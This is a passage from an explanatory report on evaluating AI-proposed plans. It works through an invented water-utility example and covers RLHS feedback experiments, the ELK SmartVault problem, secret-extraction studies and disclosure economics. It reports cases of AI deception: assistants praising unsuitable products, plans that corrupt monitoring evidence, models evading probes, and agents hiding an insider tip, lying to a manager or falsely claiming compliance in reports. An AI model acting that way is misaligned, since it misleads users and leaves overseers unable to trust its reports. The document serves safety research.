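Here s is the state of the world, such as whether a television has the feature the customer needs, z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and U(s, z) is the benefit the customer can expect given both. In both formulas, z affects what the customer does, but it affects the predicted result only in the foresight value. If an assistant praises an unsuitable television, the foresight value rises because the customer expects to like it, while the hindsight value falls because the customer buys it.

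The world model can be wrong too. *RLHS* argues that its errors give the assistant no reason to mislead anyone as long as they don't depend on what the assistant says. The designer can arrange this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. If the world model then overrates a television, it does so no matter what the assistant says about the television. The paper adds that this holds even if the assistant's own model makes the predictions.

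The argument works for wording but not for the choice of what to recommend. The assistant can still score higher by steering customers toward the overrated television. A proposer that can invent new plans has many more options to steer toward.

### The shopping experiments

The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each case had three options, described by a price and eight features, each marked present, absent or unspecified. The assistant saw all of this information, while the customer saw at most the prices and had to ask about the rest. Small Llama models played the assistant, and a larger one played the customer and served as the world model.

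The real utility of a conversation was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase didn't meet the customer's requirement. Otherwise it was the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, one customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and the suitable ones cost $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one would score 1, and the other 0.77. An assistant trained on immediate ratings recommended a third television for $1,010 and claimed that it had 8K resolution, although the table didn't specify this. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 one.

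In the hindsight condition, simulated customers learned whether their purchase met their requirement before they gave feedback. The table shows the results for shopping, first with simulated customers and then with 200 people who used a different pair of trained assistants.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
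| Simulated customers: real utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: real utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two assistants until they learned what they had bought. For restaurants and courses, training on immediate feedback also raised satisfaction but lowered real utility. Training on hindsight feedback raised real utility. When the small assistant's own model simulated the outcomes, real utility in the shopping task was still 0.12.

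These results support showing evaluators the outcome, but they don't test the full procedure. The simulated customer read the whole conversation when giving feedback, so the assistant's wording could still influence the rating. The outcomes were also easy to predict because they came from a table that already listed every feature, and no such table exists for the water under the farms.

In one failure from the paper, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the suitable ones cost $950 and $770. The assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and learned that it met the requirement, but not that a cheaper one did. This purchase scores 0.81 under the utility rule. A judge that sees only the predicted outcome of one plan can be misled in the same way, so it also needs forecasts for the rival plans and for doing nothing.

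### Selecting for the forecaster's mistakes

When the judge rates predicted consequences instead of the description, the error e in the earlier formula for best-of-N selection remains, but it comes from overestimation in the forecast rather than overstatement in the text. A larger N can still do harm under the same condition. Turner's objection also still applies, because a proposer trying to get a high rating has as much reason to look for the forecaster's mistakes as for the judge's.

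Experiments with the board game Diplomacy show how this can happen without any persuasive text. Seven players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an AI player consider up to ten candidate sets of orders. A small language model trained on past games predicted the board after each set, and the player chose the set with the best predicted board. A program that applies the game's rules then calculated what really happened.

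When the predictor's input also included the other players' orders, considering more candidates improved the results, and with ten candidates the predictor did nearly as well as the rules program. When the input included only the player's own orders, the predicted gain kept rising with the number of candidates but the real gain didn't. The extra candidates mostly gave the player more chances to find an overoptimistic forecast. The opponents in this test followed a fixed strategy, so the result may differ against people. But a planner almost never knows everyone else's moves in advance, so the case where the predictor was useful is rare.

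Suppose the utility's world model includes groundwater and its forecasts are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 5. The proposer submits variants of Plan B with the wells in slightly different places, each really worth −4. The highest forecast among 10 variants will average about 3.7, which is less than Plan A's 6. Among 100 variants, it will average about 8.5, so a harmful plan will usually win.

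*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system that tries to correct such errors in the proposals it selects. A language model predicts the results of research proposals from records of earlier experiments. The system then carries out a few of the top-rated proposals and adds their real results to the records. The paper contrasts this with WMRL, a related method that rescales predictions using a curve fitted to real results. This can lower inflated predictions, but it can't change how proposals rank because the curve always rises. Both methods need proposals that are cheap to carry out, unlike proposals for wells.

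### Plan B with and without groundwater

The world model's coverage decides the outcome in the invented water example.

| World model | Forecast for the utility | Forecast for the farms | Plan B's rating | Winner against Plan A (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out groundwater | +9 | No effect | 9 | Plan B |
| Includes groundwater | +9 | −13 | −4 | Plan A |

If the forecast leaves out groundwater, the procedure makes the same mistake as the judge that read only the description. The mistake may be harder to notice, because the forecast came from a system with no stake in the plan. Such an omission is especially likely if the same language model wrote the plan and made the forecast, since it may overlook the same things both times. A forecaster can also represent an effect internally without reporting it, which calls for different methods.

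A forecast that includes groundwater can still mislead if it gives only the most likely outcome. Suppose the survey leaves a 40% chance that the farms draw on the same aquifer. The most likely outcome is then no harm, and Plan B scores 9. Plan B's average score over both possibilities is 9 − 0.4 × 13 = 3.8, which is less than Plan A's 6. The forecast should therefore give the possible outcomes and their probabilities. It should also cover how other people might respond, because farmers who lose water may deepen their own wells and lower the water table further.

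The list of actions can also hide harm. "Operate the wells according to seasonal demand" doesn't give a pumping rate, so the world model has to fill one in. If it uses a typical rate, vague lists will score higher than lists that honestly specify heavy pumping. The designer can require a number in a fixed field, or have the world model use the highest rate the text allows. Fixed fields also keep phrases like "sustainable wellfield" out of the input when the forecaster is a language model.

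Some actions consist of words, though. If the plan includes a letter asking farmers to sell their water rights, the letter's wording affects what happens, so the world model needs the text as input.

### What language models can predict

Language models can predict the next step very accurately in simple, closed settings. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, reports about 99% accuracy for trained models in structured text games. Accuracy is lower in open-ended settings, and errors build up over several steps. In tests on computer tasks, models identified the next state more than 75% of the time but rarely got above 65% when they had to plan a whole procedure.

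Prediction is much harder when the outcome depends on other people's unknown choices. The best model that Ni and colleagues trained predicted the exact next Diplomacy board 65% of the time when given every player's orders, but only 21% of the time when given one player's. The accuracy of GPT-6-Sol, which they didn't train further, fell from 41% to 8%. Larger models and longer histories didn't close the gap. The drop was smaller on Polymarket, a betting market, where accuracy in predicting the direction of the price fell from 66% to 60%.

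Comparing two plans requires predicting how their consequences differ. Ni and colleagues changed a player's orders in ways that made no difference to the next board. Their trained models still predicted a difference in more than half of these cases when the models weren't given the other players' orders, and in about 30% when they were. A judge could therefore prefer one plan because of a difference that exists only in the forecasts.

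High average accuracy doesn't rule out a serious omission. The survey by Li and colleagues notes that a prediction can closely match a real shopping page but leave out the product the shopper was looking for. It also reports that language models often miss hidden side effects that spread through an organization. Similarly, a forecast for Plan B could get forty quantities right and omit the farms.

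Results from machine learning are more encouraging. The survey covers FOREAGENT, a system that predicts which of two candidate programs for training a model will do better. When it is confident, it runs only the predicted winner, which saved substantial time on a standard set of tasks. A wrong prediction wastes some computing time, and the run soon shows how the chosen program performed.

Even a perfect forecast may not help a system that can't use it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that could try actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting in the real one. Average success fell for six models, rose by one or two percentage points for two, and stayed the same for one. Llama-4-Maverick used the copy in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%.

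Qian and colleagues found that models often simulated their first guess and took the result as confirmation, or kept simulating without making progress. Requiring them to simulate before every action made performance even worse. The strongest model tested was GPT-5, so newer models may do better. It is probably safer to give a judge forecasts for all the plans in the same format than to let it decide what to simulate.

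### Long forecasts become descriptions again

Groundwater can take decades to respond, so a short forecast may miss most of the harm. *RLHS* gives a limit on the resulting error. Suppose each year's effects count γ times as much as the previous year's, with γ below 1. If the judge sees the true effects up to year N, its estimate of the difference between two plans can be wrong by at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference. With γ = 0.97, this limit is 72% for a 10-year forecast and 21% for a 50-year forecast.

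But a 50-year forecast of everything the wells affect could run to thousands of pages, so someone has to summarize it, and the summary is another description that can leave out the farms. It should still be safer than the proposer's summary, provided nobody trains the summarizer or the world model to get the judge's approval, which would reward wording again.

Before any plans arrive, the designer can also decide which quantities to report, but that list will have gaps, just as a fixed list of documents does. The world model could partly fix this by flagging any large predicted change in a quantity that isn't on the list.

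A program can replace the language model for predicting some effects. Li and colleagues note that when people can write down the rules of a system, a program gives the same answer every time and others can inspect it. Hydrologists already calculate how pumping lowers a water table, and an engineer can check whether a program that does this includes the neighboring wells. A program can't replace the language model for predicting how farmers will react, because nobody can write down the rules for that.

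### Designs built around a separate predictor

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a more demanding version of this separation in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their design has a world model, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier. The verifier has to prove that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model, or bound the probability that it fails to, so the result doesn't depend on how well anyone argues for the system.

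The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. A proof that Plan B harms nobody could be valid in a model without groundwater. Andrew Dickson raised this kind of objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that people lack models of the physical world detailed and accurate enough to prove much about the most serious threats. The design allows for uncertainty about the world model, so the verifier could require a plan to be acceptable under many models, but this protects the farms only if at least one of those models includes groundwater.

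Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others proposed a different design, called Scientist AI, in 2025. It centers on a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true but has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal argument for the predictor's safety.

Bengio and colleagues would train the predictor on data that separates facts from claims. A direct measurement can enter as a fact, while most text enters as a record that someone said something. The predictor would therefore treat "the wells will harm nobody" as evidence of what the proposer claimed, and estimate separately whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues specify what this sorting has to achieve but don't provide a finished method for it.

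The training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it, so the predictor has no incentive to steer events. A separate program called the scaffold uses the predictions to block an action if the log-odds of harm with the action exceed those without it by more than a set threshold. For example, if the chance of harm is 1% without the action and 3% with it, the action roughly triples the odds.

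This rule on training is hard to reconcile with the earlier remedy of carrying out the top-rated proposals and learning from the results. Those results depend partly on the predictor's forecasts, which determine which proposals are carried out. A designer could limit this problem by training the predictor on the results of randomly chosen proposals, but these would reveal few of the prediction errors that selecting top-rated proposals uncovers.

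Forecasts can also change what they predict. If the utility publishes a forecast that the farms will fail, banks may stop lending to them and so cause the failure. If it instead publishes a forecast that they will survive, that might also prove correct. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that in Bengio's design, the scaffold chooses between such self-consistent forecasts. Bengio and colleagues ask for that choice to follow written criteria that others can audit, so the people who write the criteria make part of the decision.

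Their safety argument is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such predictors are rare among all possible ones, and training doesn't directly push toward them. The proof depends on assumptions about training and explicitly excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Those mistakes matter most for Plan B, because a proposer that searches through many plans needs only one whose harm the predictor happens to miss, not a coordinated pattern of errors.

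## Getting a model to report what it knows about a plan

A forecast can mislead a judge even when it is accurate. Suppose, in the invented water example, that the world model learned from years of readings from the utility's instruments, and so predicts what those instruments will show. A new version of Plan B returns some of the pumped water to the ground next to the utility's only monitoring well. The world model correctly predicts a normal reading there, so the judge rates the plan 9, even though the farms a kilometer away still lose their water.

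To predict that reading, the world model had to compute where the water would go. It therefore probably represents the falling water table internally, although its output doesn't mention it. This is latent knowledge, meaning what a model's computation represents about a situation, whether or not the model reports it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, sets out the problem of training a model to report such knowledge. The problem is often called ELK.

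### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many devices that can stop a thief, but operating them well is too complicated for the owner. An AI system does it in four steps:

1. A planner proposes a sequence of actions.
2. A predictor forecasts the video that the camera will record if the vault takes those actions.
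3. A model trained on people's ratings of such videos rates the forecast.
4. The vault takes the actions with the highest-rated forecast.

Some action sequences stop the thief. Others let the thief swap the diamond for a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is gone. All of them can lead to the same video, so they get the same rating.

The predictor hasn't made a mistake in any of these cases. In the earlier notation, the vault picks the actions a with the highest U(W(a)), but W(a) is now a forecast of the evidence people will see. That evidence can look good because the plan worked or because the plan corrupted it. A wider search will favor plans that corrupt the evidence if that is easier than protecting the diamond.

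The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are sensible but don't want to rely on them. A capable enough planner might get around them all, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes questioning the predictor, the model that forecasts the video a plan would produce. If it correctly forecasts the video of a fake diamond, its computation presumably distinguishes the fake from the real one. The proposal therefore adds a second output, the reporter, which uses the same computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

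### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious way to train the reporter is to ask it about situations people understand and reward correct answers. For example, a weak AI system could operate the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy enough for people to notice. The hope is that a reporter that answers these questions honestly will also answer harder ones honestly.

But at least two kinds of reporter would get a perfect score. The direct translator finds what the predictor's computation represents about the diamond and puts it into words. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in the room, the translator searches those points for the diamond. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that answer.

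| Case | What the video shows | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open theft | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| Clumsy tampering | A photo of the diamond, visibly taped over the lens | No | No | Yes |
| Undetectable tampering | The diamond | No | Yes | No, because people would answer wrongly |

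The reporters' answers differ only when tampering is undetectable, and nobody can answer reliably in those cases. The training score therefore gives no reason to prefer the translator.

Mistakes in the training data make this problem worse because they lead training to favor the simulator. Suppose there are 1,000 training questions, and subtle tampering fooled the people who answered 10 of them. The simulator matches all 1,000 answers, while the translator matches only 990. Adding harder questions without better answers would increase the simulator's advantage.

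A proposer's description of its plan is also a report, an answer to the question "What will this plan do?" The proposer's reward depends on what the judge believes after reading it. One proposer might write down what its own computation represents, while another writes whatever the judge would find convincing. Both get the same rating if the judge can check everything, but the second gets a higher rating when the judge can't, as with the farms. Training on a judge's ratings can therefore be worse than the SmartVault's training, because the SmartVault's trainers at least try to leave out questions they can't answer.

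### Training proposals and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas by looking for counterexamples. One person proposes a training method, and another describes a possible situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. A single plausible failure is enough to reject the method, even if that failure is unlikely.

In one proposal, the answers come instead from a person who operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching the video, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer says the diamond is safe and loses reward for it.

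The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter can do as well in training as the translator. But a more capable planner might exploit something nobody knows, such as an obscure property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory. The reporter would then say the diamond is safe.

That reporter would still be very useful to the invented utility. Hydrologists know that pumping can lower a neighbor's well, so a reporter that reasoned like a thorough hydrologist would flag Plan B. The counterexample matters when a plan works in a way that no expert understands.

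Another proposal is to penalize complexity during training. The simulator has to model how people reason about the whole situation, while the translator only needs to find where the predictor represents the diamond. If the translator is simpler, the penalty should favor it.

But the translator's complexity depends on how the predictor represents the room. If the predictor uses atoms and fields, getting from those to "there is a diamond on the pedestal" could be more complicated than modeling a person, and the penalty would then favor the simulator. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalizing computing time, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. They think this could still fail if the simulator can answer the training questions without much reasoning.

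The center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers are harder to predict or more sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter can earn this reward without becoming more honest, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

### What correct feedback can't guarantee

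In 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some solution works even in the worst case. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a limit on one kind of solution in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the model considers most likely. If a model is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are also truthful. On questions people can check, rewarding truthful answers therefore rewards honesty.

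The difficulty is how the model answers questions it wasn't trained on. In one example, a model learns from an engineer's labels to say whether programs are correct. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict either whether a program works or what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ only for programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Friedl and colleagues prove two results about this:

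- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, any model that earns the highest possible reward will give the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method with no preference among equally capable models may produce one that gives the evaluator's answers.

The second result means that nobody can be certain of getting an honest model this way, but an honest model could still be likely. Real training methods favor some models over others with the same score, and they might happen to favor honest ones. The proof also doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's computation as well as its answers.

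It assumes that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. This leaves out the problem of translating between a model's picture of the world and a person's, which *ARC's first technical report* calls the core difficulty.

### Models that deny what they know

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues published a method for finding knowledge inside language models without using labeled answers. Fabien Roger and colleagues published tests for detecting tampered measurements in 2023, and Alex Mallen and colleagues published experiments on "quirky" models in 2024.

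In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) gave models secrets so that the researchers would know the right answers. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. Another tailored its advice to the user's gender but denied knowing it. A third followed coded instructions in the prompt without revealing them. A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret using various techniques.

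The most effective techniques used only the model's inputs and outputs. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. In another, they had the model write the user's side of the conversation. These techniques revealed the user's gender and the coded instructions more than 90% of the time. Guessing would get the gender right half the time, and the auditor had five guesses at the instructions. The techniques worked much less well for the secret word.

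Tools that read the models' internal activity generally helped the auditor too, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activity at that moment may not contain the secret. If the same is true of plans, it is better to examine a proposer's computation while it is choosing the well sites than while it is answering a question about the farms.

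An earlier draft of the study greatly overstated how well these tools find the secret word, because the training data was so narrow that the secret left obvious traces in the model's activity. The researchers then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. A planted secret may still be easier to find than knowledge a model picked up in ordinary training.

### A reporter trained to read another model

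In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built something close to the reporter in the SmartVault. Their oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations, the numbers that model computes while processing text, and answers questions about them in plain language. They trained it on about a million examples with known answers. The questions covered what instructions the other model had received, whether a statement was true, and which words came before or after a passage.

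The researchers then tried the oracle on secret-keeping models like those of Cywiński and colleagues, without training it on those models' activations. It identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internals. It scored 59% on the coded instructions, compared with 52%. On two of the three kinds of secret, it matched or beat the best technique that didn't read internals.

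These tests resemble the undetectable tampering in the SmartVault because the text didn't reveal the secret, so a reporter that only simulated a human reader would have had to guess it. The results are evidence that the oracle can translate some of what another model's computation represents. But the secrets were simple and easy to put into words, unlike the knowledge of a model that represents the world in terms of atoms.

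The oracle was less successful at recovering facts about invented people. The researchers trained models on their biographies and gave the oracle the activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. It correctly answered questions about the person, such as their favorite food, about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained reader was correct about 5% of the time on the open models.

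Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracle often guesses wrong and is not trained to express uncertainty. A judge that asked it whether the farms would lose water could get a definite answer even if the oracle had found nothing relevant.

### Training against the reader

Neither study shows how well these methods work on a model trained to evade them. The secret-keeping models had learned to resist direct questions, but not replies that someone else had started for them or tools that read their activations. Cywiński and colleagues recommend that future work test models that keep their secrets more robustly.

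*RL-Obfuscation* (2025) studies this problem by training models against probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations. The researchers then retrained a probe on data that included some of the trained model's outputs, and its performance stopped improving once those outputs made up 5% of the data. Retraining a probe may therefore need only a few examples, but somebody first has to find outputs that evaded it.

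*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines how activation oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts when they are trained further. A designer who adapts an oracle to groundwater plans should therefore test it again on models with known secrets.

Selecting plans by a reader's verdict also favors harmful plans that the reader misses, even if nobody trains the proposer against it. As with a judge that forecasts first, a larger pool is more likely to contain such a plan. Using the reader's verdict as a training reward would favor these plans much more strongly.

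### What the judge would still have to ask

A reporter that solved the problem would answer the judge's questions honestly, but its answers could still be wrong. If the world model leaves out groundwater, an honest reporter will report that the farms won't lose any water.

Christiano and colleagues ask only for what they call narrow elicitation, in which the reporter answers questions that already make sense to people and have a clear answer for anyone who knew what was happening. It doesn't have to explain new concepts or settle borderline cases. Christiano and colleagues think this may be enough even for powerful AI, because people who stay safe can settle the harder questions later.

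The judge can also ask a narrow question about why the evidence looks the way it does. In the version of Plan B that returns water to the ground, the judge could ask, "Will the monitoring well read normally because the water table is stable?" The honest answer is no, and the judge can ask the question without knowing how the plan keeps the reading normal.

That kind of question wouldn't expose the original Plan B, which doesn't interfere with any instrument. An honest reporter would confirm that every reading is accurate, and the farms would still lose their water. The judge would have to ask about the farms. It could ask whether the plan will harm anyone, but the answer might depend on what counts as harm, for example if the utility pays the farmers for their losses. Asking "What else should I know?" leaves the reporter to decide what matters, which is the problem Yudkowsky raised about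 summaries.

The designer can partly make up for this by asking the same narrow question many times. For instance, the judge could ask, for each property within ten kilometers of the wells, whether the water level there will fall by more than a meter. This would find the farms even if nobody had thought of them. It wouldn't reveal that pumping would draw salt water into the farms' own wells unless somebody had also thought to ask about salt.

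## Writing a disclosure requirement and knowing its limits

A judge's narrow questions cover only the effects someone has thought to ask about. A disclosure requirement makes the proposer responsible for naming important effects before anyone asks. If the requirement is only to "report anything important," the proposer still decides what is important, so the designer should define what counts as important as fully as possible in advance.

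### A requirement for the water utility

This short requirement is invented, like the utility. It measures effects on the same scale as the values of the plans.

1. List every effect of the plan, wanted or unwanted, on the utility, its customers, its neighbors, other water users and wildlife.
2. Include an effect if its probability times its size is at least 0.2, or if it is irreversible and at least 1% likely. Add up the losses of everyone who suffers the same kind of harm before applying this limit.
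3. Cover construction and the 50 years after it, and say when each effect would start.
4. Give each effect a probability and a range of sizes, and name the evidence. If you don't know, write "unknown" and say what would settle the question.
5. Name the alternatives you rejected, including doing nothing, and say what each would do better than this plan.
6. List the documents you read and the questions you did not investigate.
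7. Begin the summary with the largest expected losses, in numbers.

Plan B's original description might have been "Four new wells will secure the town's water through dry summers, for a net benefit of 9." Under the requirement, it would begin differently:

> Pumping will almost certainly lower the water table under the neighboring farms, starting within five years. Judging by the geological survey and the well register, the farms will lose about 13 (range 9 to 17). The utility will gain 9, so the plan is worth about −4 overall. Drilling fewer wells would leave the farms unharmed but supply less water. Nobody has studied effects on the river.

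The judge would now rate Plan B at −4 and choose Plan A.

The limit in item 2 is based on probability times size because a minimum probability alone would miss some serious risks. A rule that covered only effects at least 5% likely would leave out a 2% chance of losing 100. Adding up the losses stops a proposer from dividing a harm into pieces too small to report. If 100 farms share the loss of 13, each loses only 0.13. Securities and environmental law have their own tests of which facts are important enough to disclose, but a designer still has to choose numbers like these.

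Item 5 can also expose an omission. The main advantage of drilling fewer wells is that it spares the farms, so an honest comparison would have to mention them.

### Why nobody can verify that the list is complete

The judge can check each effect on the list. If the description says the farms will lose 13, a hydrologist can calculate how far the water will fall and an economist can estimate what that costs. But the judge can't confirm the claim that nothing else matters, because it covers every effect that nobody has named. However many checks succeed, there could still be an unlisted effect that matters, and finding one would disprove the claim.

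Some negative claims are easier to check because they cover a limited set of things. For example, a hydrologist can check "No private well within ten kilometers will fall by more than a meter" by going through the wells in the register. The designer should ask for claims like this where possible.

"I have reported everything I know" is a different claim, because it is about the proposer's knowledge. Even if it is true, the plan may have effects the proposer doesn't know about. To verify the claim, the judge would need to elicit the proposer's latent knowledge, and nobody has a reliable method for that.

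### Effects the proposer hides, misses or buries

A description can fail to warn the judge about the farms in three ways, which call for different remedies.

| What went wrong | In the invented example | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer knew and left it out | It read the well register but wrote nothing about the farms | Penalties, questioning the model |
| The proposer didn't know | It never had the register | Better information, a wider search |
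| The proposer stated it but buried it | It mentioned "seasonal adjustment in nearby groundwater" on page 40 | A fixed order, required numbers |

Recent experiments with language-model agents include clear cases of deliberate omission. In an example from *When Agents Collude* (2026), a small, older model traded shares on an insider tip. In its private reasoning, the model planned to leave the tip out of its report to a manager, and the report cited only public information. When the manager asked about the decision, the model again said it had relied only on public data.

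*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) used a similar trading scenario to test whether concealment depends on what the manager already knows. When the manager didn't know about the tip, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher for a Gemma model and 13 points higher for a Qwen model. But these differences shrank to 8 points and 1 point when the question was framed negatively. Still, it may help to tell a proposer that the judge will also have the well register.

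Asking a model whether it has been honest may reveal little. *Trilemma* (2026) tested agents that had to balance honesty against confidentiality and completing a task. 41 agents made a specific false claim, 66 misdirected without making one, and 28 did neither. About half of the agents that misdirected recognized what they were doing but rationalized it, often calling it honest because they had invented nothing. Developers can train models to confess afterward, but the disclosure requirement should cover the water level under the farms rather than the model's honesty.

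Agents can also leave out problems they noticed earlier. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents worked in folders with a planted file that could run unwanted code. The code ran in 62 trials, but only 13 of the final reports mentioned the security issue, even though some of the agents that left it out had shown earlier that they were aware of it. One agent mentioned the file but claimed it had never run, while an independent log showed 19 runs.

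*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) found misleading wording more often than complete omission. It classified 172 final reports from ten models that had broken a rule during their work. Only 2 reports left the violation out entirely. Another 60 falsely claimed that the agent had complied, 48 described the action without calling it a violation, and 62 disclosed the violation, often with a justification. The runs were selected, so the counts don't show how often agents break rules. But a judge that only looked for missing facts would have overlooked the 48 reports that didn't call the action a violation.

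### When silence reveals bad news

Economists have studied when a seller will disclose unfavorable facts without being forced to. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose boxes can hold up to 100 apples. Buyers can count the apples later, so the seller can't lie, but the seller can say nothing or make a vague statement. If the label says "at least six apples," a buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven." By the same reasoning, a buyer concludes that an unlabeled box is empty. Any seller with apples therefore does best by stating the exact number.

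The same reasoning applies to proposals worth 0, 5 or 10, each equally likely. Suppose every proposer knows its plan's value and can either prove it or stay silent.

- If everyone stays silent, the judge rates each plan at the average, 5. The proposer with a plan worth 10 does better by disclosing.
- Silence then comes only from plans worth 0 or 5, so the judge rates it at 2.5, and the proposer with a plan worth 5 discloses too.
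- Only plans worth 0 are left, so the judge rates silence at 0.

Economists call this unraveling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman with several facts to report. He acknowledges that the result assumes the buyer can tell when the salesman is hiding something, which is the kind of completeness check a judge lacks.

Full disclosure is still possible when disclosing has a modest cost. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure can fail only if some sellers would do worse by paying to disclose than by letting buyers assume the worst. In the example, the proposer whose plan is worth 5 would get 4 after a disclosure cost of 1, which is still better than 0.

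Unraveling also needs a skeptical reader, and language models may be too trusting. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models bargained over groceries while only one side knew both sides' price limits. The informed agents averaged 1.0 to 1.3 for honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie and 1 is misleading but technically true. The uninformed agents averaged 2.3 to 2.7 for credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. Training the agents to make more money made them less honest. GPT-5.2, one of the five bargainers, gave these scores, so they may not be impartial. Bargainers also don't normally reveal their price limits, so proposers may behave differently.

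A designer can build the skepticism into the scoring. If the box for neighboring wells is blank on Plan B's form, the judge can assume the largest plausible loss, 17. Plan A's proposer can avoid this deduction by writing that repairing leaks involves no new pumping, a claim that is easy to check.

### When silence could be ignorance

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why company managers withhold information that would affect the share price but not future earnings. One of Dye's explanations, according to Smith in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has any information.

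Return to the proposals worth 0, 5 and 10, but suppose half the proposers don't know their plans' values and can't prove their ignorance. Out of six proposers, three are uninformed, with plans worth 5 on average, and the other three know that their plans are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the informed proposers with plans worth 5 and 10 disclose, four remain silent. Their average value is

(5 + 5 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 3.75.

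The proposer with the worst plan now gains 3.75 by staying silent. A proposer with a plan worth 5 still prefers to disclose, so this outcome is stable. The judge is right on average, but it overrates the hidden bad plan by 3.75 and underrates each uninformed proposer's plan by 1.25 on average. If only one proposer in ten were uninformed, the judge would value a silent proposer's plan at 1.25.

This can change the decision about the wells. In the example of a hundred invented sites, Plan B is worth 9 at ninety sites and −4 at the other ten because of the farms. Suppose half the proposers know whether their wells would harm anyone, and the judge can verify a statement that they wouldn't. The informed proposers at 45 harmless sites make that statement. The other 55 proposers say nothing, and ten of their sites are harmful. A judge that reasons correctly deducts 13 × 10/55, or about 2.4, from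 Plan B's 9 when the proposer is silent, so Plan B scores 6.6 and still beats Plan A's 6.

If 90% of the proposers are informed, only 19 are silent, and 10 of their sites are harmful. The deduction rises to 6.8, Plan B scores 2.2, and Plan A wins. The designer can therefore make silence stronger evidence of harm by ensuring that the proposer is informed, for example by giving it the well register and logging that it read the register. A judge that ignores whether a proposer was informed will be too lenient with informed proposers or too harsh with uninformed ones.

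*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, so buyers can't tell a bad result from an inconclusive one. The utility can reduce this problem by recording each groundwater test before it begins and requiring the proposer to report every result, including inconclusive ones.

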